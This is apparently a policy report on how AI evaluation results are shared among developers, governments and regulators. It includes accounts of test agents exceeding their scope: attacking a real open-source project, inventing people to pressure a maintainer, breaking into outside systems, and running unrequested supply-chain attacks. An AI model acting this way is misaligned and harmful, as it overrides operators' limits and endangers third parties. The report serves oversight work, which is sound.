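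This is a general problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that results are weak evidence about settings other than the one tested, and weaker still when applied to the whole system around a model. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may miss how models behave as a conversation develops.

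News coverage can leave out the caveats that a customer most needs. OpenAI found the Claude models weaker than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests, and in one scenario Claude did better with its reasoning switched off. Yet VentureBeat told its business readers that both companies had found reasoning models, including Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks. It is safer for a deployer to treat published results as a list of failures to test for in its own system than as a ranking of products.

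### What deployers learn in use

Deployers see failures that no evaluation before release would catch. Staff at a hospital might notice that an AI assistant gives sound answers at the start of a shift-long conversation and unsafe ones near the end. They can complain to the software company that sold it, which may or may not tell the model's developer. If the developer is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, it may choose to warn the other five members. Other hospitals that use the same model might not hear about the problem.

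Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to the system's provider and to the authorities. A bank's system for judging customers' creditworthiness falls under these rules, but its customer-service assistant normally does not. The provider is whoever built the system, so the report may not reach the company that trained the model.

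It is harder to decide how near misses should be reported. The Frontier Model Forum thinks mandatory reporting should cover only clearly defined incidents, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones, and that the rest should be shared voluntarily. That is a reasonable division, but the Forum's own voluntary agreement is closed to banks and hospitals. In the United States, both already belong to information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same sector warn each other of cyberattacks. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director argued to Congress for adapting existing channels like these to frontier AI instead of creating new ones. Because the centres deal with cyberattacks, they would suit reports of jailbreaks better than reports of a model giving the wrong dose.

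### Competition law, liability and rivalry

Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate on matters such as prices and output, but American regulators have long accepted that rivals may share security warnings. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little legal risk if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for AI but says it probably does not settle questions about capabilities, the pace of development or release dates.

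Evaluation results can include both technical threat information and commercially sensitive information. The wording of a jailbreak is much like a technical threat warning. But rivals could use an unreleased model's score on a long programming task to judge how strong the next product will be and perhaps when to expect it. A careful lawyer would probably let the company share the jailbreak but not the score, even though the score might reveal the greater danger.

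Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not require one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow development together. An agreement to slow development could restrict output, which makes it legally far riskier than exchanging test results. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects the companies of trying to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

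Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower answer, a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from them. Their text is now in an annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which cites Bloomberg. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still discussing whether existing law was enough. Companies may need only clearer guidance to share results. Meserole asked Congress for such guidance on both export controls and competition law.

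Liability may be a stronger deterrent to sharing. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A company that describes such incidents to rivals creates evidence that it knew about them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants voluntary sharing not to trigger a duty to report. Companies would speak more freely under that rule, but developers could also know about a danger without any regulator hearing of it.

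Developers remain rivals even where the law is clear. SQ Magazine noted that the 2025 exercise took place even though Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. The elicitation method is often the most useful part of a result because it lets another company repeat the test, but it is also the part most likely to improve a competitor's model.

### The comparison with aviation

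Lehane defended the companies' talks by pointing to the airlines, which compete for passengers but cooperate on safety. US airlines contribute flight-recorder data and crews' reports of their own mistakes to a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The non-profit MITRE pools the records without identifying the crew or the airline. An airline can compare, for example, its rate of unstable landing approaches with the industry's. Under federal rules, the aviation regulator may not use flight data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

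This protection directly addresses the fear of liability, and AI developers could use something like it. Anonymity would be much harder to copy. Dozens of airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so an anonymous record could come from any of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a transcript or an unusually high score may be enough to identify one. Airlines also measure unstable approaches in the same units, while OpenAI and Anthropic could not precisely compare even their blackmail rates. A leaked jailbreak is also more dangerous than a leaked record of a bad landing.

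The protection also works in aviation because it is combined with strong compulsory rules. Airlines must report accidents, independent investigators examine them, and the regulator can ground an aircraft. An AI scheme that copied the immunity without those rules would protect companies while requiring little of them.

The airlines are also deployers, operating aircraft that Boeing and Airbus build, and their pooled records show how those aircraft perform in daily service. The Frontier Model Forum's members are more like the manufacturers. A closer equivalent to the airlines' pool would collect failures reported by banks, hospitals and other users of the same few models. Anonymity would be easier because thousands of organisations may use one model. A bank that reported a bad answer would also reveal little about how the developer built the model.

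## Voluntary testing agreements with the US and British governments

Governments also get evaluation results from developers by agreement, and produce their own by testing the developers' models. CAISI does this in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. Developers can decline to take part, and neither institute can stop a release.

### How a test runs

The company and the institute first sign an agreement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's role is to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.

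The company then gives the testers access to a model, often before release and often with its safeguards reduced. For ordinary customers, filters called classifiers detect and block dangerous requests. Developers let UK AISI switch these filters off so that they don't hide what the model can do. UK AISI did so for the hacking tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026).

Next, the testers give the model a task. For hacking, they often use a cyber range, a simulated network with built-in weaknesses. On a range called The Last Ones, an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools) tries to complete a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers repeat each task because results vary. The Chinese model Kimi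 K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Staff can then use software to scan the transcripts for suspicious passages and have experts read them.

Developers don't always learn the same amount from government tests of their models. After agents misbehaved in a British test in July 2026, UK AISI investigated together with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI was able to publish its own account, including what the task prompt had allowed and which systems the prompt had ruled out. Developers have less assurance in the US, where agencies share their assessments of hacking ability with developers "as appropriate" under a presidential order of June 2026. A company might therefore hand over its best model and learn only whether the model crossed a threshold.

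Whether the public sees anything is a separate decision, and American and British practice on this moved apart during 2026.

### American agreements before the order

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the US government in 2024. That November and December, the US and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI still lists both evaluations among its publications.

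The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 but left its main work largely unchanged. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the president's AI Action Plan. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to the article, every major American developer now takes part, although Meta was not among the five companies. The total does not show how many results were made public.

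CAISI was already in a weak position. It has no permanent basis in law, and in April the administration had pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that his ties to the company worried White House officials. Companies that hand over unreleased models need to believe that the tester treats them all alike, and his removal probably made that harder to believe.

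### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route into government, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had only a consulting role through NIST.

The three lead agencies had 60 days to do two things. One was to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

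- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, although some news reports described it as a period before public release. The difference matters for staged releases, such as the one Anthropic announced in April, which would give selected partners its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. If a company released a covered model this way, the government would get access before those partners and perhaps long before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a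 company that offered three days would still meet the terms. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that somebody with legitimate access will steal or leak the model. These conditions mainly protect the developer. The order requires only that they be "appropriate", which leaves their content to the agencies. It does not settle whether testers need security clearances, how long the government may keep its access or whether the NSA may use a model for its own intelligence work. The answers may be in the framework, which the administration has not published.

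The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are broader, since the centre also tests for biological and chemical risks.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* recounts that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Although participation is voluntary, TechTarget warns that it may be an unofficial requirement for firms with government contracts.

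### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by the beginning of August, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Five weeks later, the White House had still not released the text or said when it might (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

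Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell which abilities the reviewers tested, whether they found any problems or whether OpenAI fixed them.

### CAISI's public findings

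About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. They also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. These details come from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

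Officials disagreed about the change. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security, but others in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's powers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that an overzealous process could slow companies down, no matter who ran it. In August, Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

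In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping. NIST has continued to post some of the centre's work since June:

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | After the model's release on June 16 | Chinese model |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 23 | Chinese model |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on August 14 | Chinese model |
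| Key practices for incidents, with the NSA and CISA | October 16 | Guidance |
| Draft on uplift studies | November 24 | Guidance |

The centre has therefore only partly resumed publication. It reports on Chinese models and on methods, but it does not appear to have published an assessment devoted to an American company's model since the order. The November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns methods and is open for comment until February 22 ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence").

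The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a government can publish detailed test results without telling attackers how to break into a system. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. NIST also cautions that the simulated network has no active defenders, that models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and that Kimi K3's overall score depends on a single benchmark.

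The comparison is less useful for judging the threat from publicly available models, because the testers had disabled safeguards that are switched on in the public versions of the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal might find the weaker Chinese model more useful than a stronger American one that refuses.

In their October guidance, the agencies ask companies for more openness than the government has shown about its own reviews. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies ask companies to report control incidents and near misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. They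 also want companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Closer ties to the White House

CAISI's independence is now in doubt, as well as its openness. In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On November 8, the Associated Press cited two former officials, who asked not to be named, as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

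Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press also reports the opposite view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More money would help but would not reassure a foreign regulator or a bank that the published findings were complete. An informal reporting line is also harder to scrutinise, because outsiders may not know who can change a report. The centre has had no permanent director since Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

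Meanwhile, the administration has asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not on that list. Weeks later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

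An outside auditor could check things that a short government test would miss, such as whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. But companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. In the Associated Press's November story, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing still has if companies set up internal evaluations or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester doesn't depend on the company for income and can draw on classified knowledge of real attackers. Those advantages help outsiders much less if they never see the results.

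### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation, but it names the models and developers in its published findings. In spring 2026 it published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In August it published its most revealing report, about a test that went wrong.

The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

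Staff then reviewed every run and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

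UK AISI published the number of runs for both models, so readers can calculate rates. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed the task had no permitted solution. However, some agents went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed.

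The institute acknowledged that it had not told the agents to avoid tricking people, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. A headline such as "Mythos 5 attacked a real software project" would have left out these mistakes and made the model look like the only cause.

UK AISI also disclosed the incident in stages, starting with those who could limit the damage. Before publishing, it told GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted. It then published a summary and a longer technical report, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. In October it published posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

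On September 28, UK AISI published a more systematic finding. It had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, again without the cyber classifiers. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install), even though nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulation let UK AISI study the behaviour it had seen in July without exposing real programmers to it.

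OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the secret American review. A company thinking of letting Astra run unattended on its network could learn from the British finding that it should restrict what the agent can reach, but it could learn nothing comparable from the American review. However, OpenAI had begun to release Astra on September 3, according to Agence France-Presse's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the first customers had the model for more than three weeks before they could read the British finding.

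UK AISI also chooses what to publish, so readers can't tell from its list of publications how many tests produced no report, or whether a developer ever persuaded the institute to leave something out.

### The arguments over secrecy

Some secrecy in government testing is easy to defend. The tasks in a classified hacking benchmark could teach attackers, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score well or badly. The government may also know about foreign hackers' methods from sources it can't reveal. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that strongly criticises the framework, accepts that some details should stay classified.

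Secrecy may also help keep companies in a voluntary scheme, since a company that expects the government to publish an embarrassing result a week before a launch might stop submitting models. The British experience suggests that this risk is manageable. UK AISI published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 in August, and in early September Altman still told Axios that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important. One company's public statement is limited evidence, and a company might react differently if it lost a large contract because of a finding.

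The hazard argument is much weaker for scores and general findings. CAISI reported publicly that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access, even though the model's developer planned to let anyone download it within days. If such findings were too dangerous to publish, this assessment should have been among the first kept secret. A similar summary about an American model behind filters would be less useful to criminals. The assessment also gives average scores for the best American models, and their developers already advertise what the models can do. This weakens a possible objection from officials that a detailed account of American strengths would show foreign spies which models are worth stealing.

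Cato mainly objects that the administration has hidden the rules as well as the results. The public does not know how a covered model is defined, what criteria it is assessed against, which companies were invited or which partners get early access. Cato argues that this lets people suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails, and that narrow restrictions could protect the hazardous details. It also argues that secrecy hurts deployers, because a deployer that can read the evaluation can more easily tell whether a failure in use comes from the model or from its own installation.

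Trump's order is mostly about protecting computer systems, whereas Cato assumes that the purpose of testing is to build public trust. A secret review could help protect those systems if it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had the same model, but then nobody should treat participation as a safety certificate. Cato also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after the government had cleared the model, which the order does not resolve.

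The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This argument holds even if every test result must stay classified, because a rule about who qualifies for review contains no instructions for an attack.

### Who has read the rules

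The group's request was part of a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right, which it led with Americans for Responsible Innovation. The organisations argue that secrecy favours the biggest companies. Drawing on reporting by Semafor, Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

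A company that knows the rules can estimate early whether its next model will be covered, leave time for the review and prepare the evidence that reviewers want. Competitors without that knowledge may have to guess, or hire somebody who has seen the rules. Participating companies can also help the government choose which partners get early access, and those partners may well become customers.

The effect on most small developers is probably modest for now, because participation is voluntary and few of them build models that hack well enough to interest the NSA. Small developers that release their models' weights have more reason to worry. The framework assumes that a developer gives a model first to the government, then to trusted partners and only later to everyone else. An open-weight developer often releases its model to everyone at once, and it can't withdraw the copies if the government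 raises a concern afterwards. It would therefore benefit more than OpenAI from knowing the threshold in advance.

The preview also undermines the argument that hiding the criteria could stop developers from tailoring their models to the test, because the developers with the most advanced models are the most likely to have seen the framework. They may not have seen the classified tasks, but the government could keep those secret even if it published everything else.

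## What the law makes developers tell regulators, and what it keeps confidential

The British and American testing schemes are voluntary, but the European Union and California already require some disclosure by law, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. Each law sets its own disclosure tiers. Developers publish some of what they know, usually after removing sensitive details, and send some only to officials.

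The laws apply to few companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and single out developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

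### The model report that goes to Brussels

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A Code of Practice supplies the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they have to prove compliance another way.

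*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office two documents. One is a safety framework, which defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards for each level and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

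The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the developer has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that view would no longer hold. The developer also describes the safeguards and their limits, and outlines its plans for the model's development over the next six months.

The evaluation results in this report go well beyond those in a typical system card. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare with human scores. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss uncommon behavior. If a model cheats in 20% of its runs, five random transcripts have a 67%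 chance of including at least one cheat, and the chance falls to 23% if it cheats in 5% of runs.

Developers also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why no outside evaluator took part.

The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification for release but not the detailed test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results. The developer normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

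Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where a national security law requires it. For example, if the NSA runs its classified hacking benchmark on an American company's model and tells the company the result, the company may have to leave that result out of its report to the AI Office.

The public is entitled to much less than regulators. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they are the first to judge what is necessary. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information.

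A separate chapter of the Code covers technical documentation for firms that build products on a model. Its standard form marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or those firms. The firms should get their part within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the European Commission (2025) text, the AI Office gets its part only on request, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office.

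### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). They must also protect investigations, national security and legal proceedings. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must guard it against cyberattacks and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

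The deletion rule can leave the AI Office without evaluation records that the developer still holds. Under the Code, a developer keeps a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release. If a model causes serious harm in the sixth year and the AI Office has already deleted its copy, investigators will depend on the developer's copy.

Article 78 restricts what happens to information after a developer hands it over, but does not entitle the developer to refuse a request because the answer is secret. Authorities may still issue warnings and exchange information with one another, and in some circumstances with foreign regulators. The protection of trade secrets also does not apply in cases listed in a separate EU directive, including the disclosure of misconduct to protect the public interest. An employee who reveals that a company falsified its safety tests may therefore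 have a defence.

### The first requests for information

The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to take specific measures. If safeguards are inadequate, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

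The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on August 26. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

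The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The answers about access should help the AI Office judge how much weight to give an outside review in a Model Report. The Commission also sent guidance on how companies should arrange outside evaluations.

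The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and "simple" has a legal meaning. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems under the AI Office's control, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 is stricter for developers of general-purpose models, who "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. In practice, Euractiv reports, a company that does not answer gets another request before it risks a fine. Developers therefore have some room to delay.

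### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations, all during evaluations. Under the Code, a developer must file a first report within five days of learning of its model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

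It is unclear whether these deadlines apply to a model still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two companies' incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

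If the narrower reading is right, the AI Office's claim to information is weakest at the stage when developers discover most of their models' dangerous abilities. It would still get the results at release, but only after the company has decided that the model is safe enough to sell.

### California's three parts

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before or when they release a model, send certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

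A large developer must summarise, in its public report on a new model, its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. The law sets no standard for the quality of the assessments. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025), developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

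SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require them to send it to the state, so the redacted material normally stays with the company.

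Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. For example, an agent that writes code inside a developer's network might disable the software that monitors it. Developers send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The California Legislature exempted the summaries and the incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask to see government documents.

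Unlike the AI Office, California's regulator therefore does not get a fuller version of what the public reads. For a model already on sale, a state official may know no more about the test results than anyone who has read the system card.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's approach. Developers must publish a report before or at release, and large developers must also publish their safety framework. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on other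 developers' models are exempt. A New York bank whose assistant runs on another developer's model therefore has no duty under the act to report the assistant's failures.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger middle tier. The public would have seen a redacted safety protocol, while the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have seen it with only the redactions that federal law required. The 2026 amendment replaced that article with a new one.

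Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

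Accounts differ on who sees the audit. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that companies must publish the results. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed, describes a public summary and a redacted version for regulators. If the second account is right, only the company and its auditor will have the complete findings. That would still improve on California's arrangement, because someone outside the company would have checked whether it kept its promises. But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework can approve a company that follows a weak one.

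### One finding in the EU and California

Suppose a large San Francisco developer has signed the EU's Code. On March 1, 2027, its testers find that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks without human help. This exceeds the hacking threshold in the developer's framework. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model in Europe and California on June 1.

| Date | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | Public |
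|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | Notice that the model meets the EU's computing threshold; the unredacted framework | The published framework | The published framework |
| March 1 | Nothing, unless it asks | Nothing | Nothing |
| March to May | Nothing, unless it asks | A summary of the risks of internal use, if the company has assessed them | Nothing |
| June 1 | The full Model Report, or an interim one | The public report | A summary of the assessments and results, possibly redacted |
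| By June 22 | The full Model Report, if the company delayed it | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Later | Updates, normally at least every six months | Further summaries about internal use | Reports on new or substantially modified versions |

For three months, no rule in either place requires the company to announce that the model has passed the threshold. The incident rules don't help because they mostly concern harm that has already happened. The AI Office knows from the framework what the threshold is and roughly when the company expected to reach it, so it could time a request well, but it would have to guess that the model had passed the threshold.

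California's office could be the first to learn of the finding if the company's engineers are already using the model and the company has assessed the danger of that use. The company might report in its summary that the model is capable at hacking and that staff run it only on isolated machines. If the finding concerned biological weapons instead, the company might leave it out, because the main danger would come from outside users rather than its own staff.

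After June 1, the AI Office has the scores, the elicitation method and sample transcripts, while the public report might disclose only that the model reached the company's "high" level for hacking and that new filters reduce the risk. Californian officials would need an investigation to get more than the public report. A deployer in the EU or California might learn nothing more about the tests.

If the company decided in May that the model was too dangerous to sell, it would not have to produce the Model Report or California's public report. California's confidential summary could then be the only routine disclosure about the model, and it would be required only if the company kept using the model.

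### Trade secrets and requests for public records

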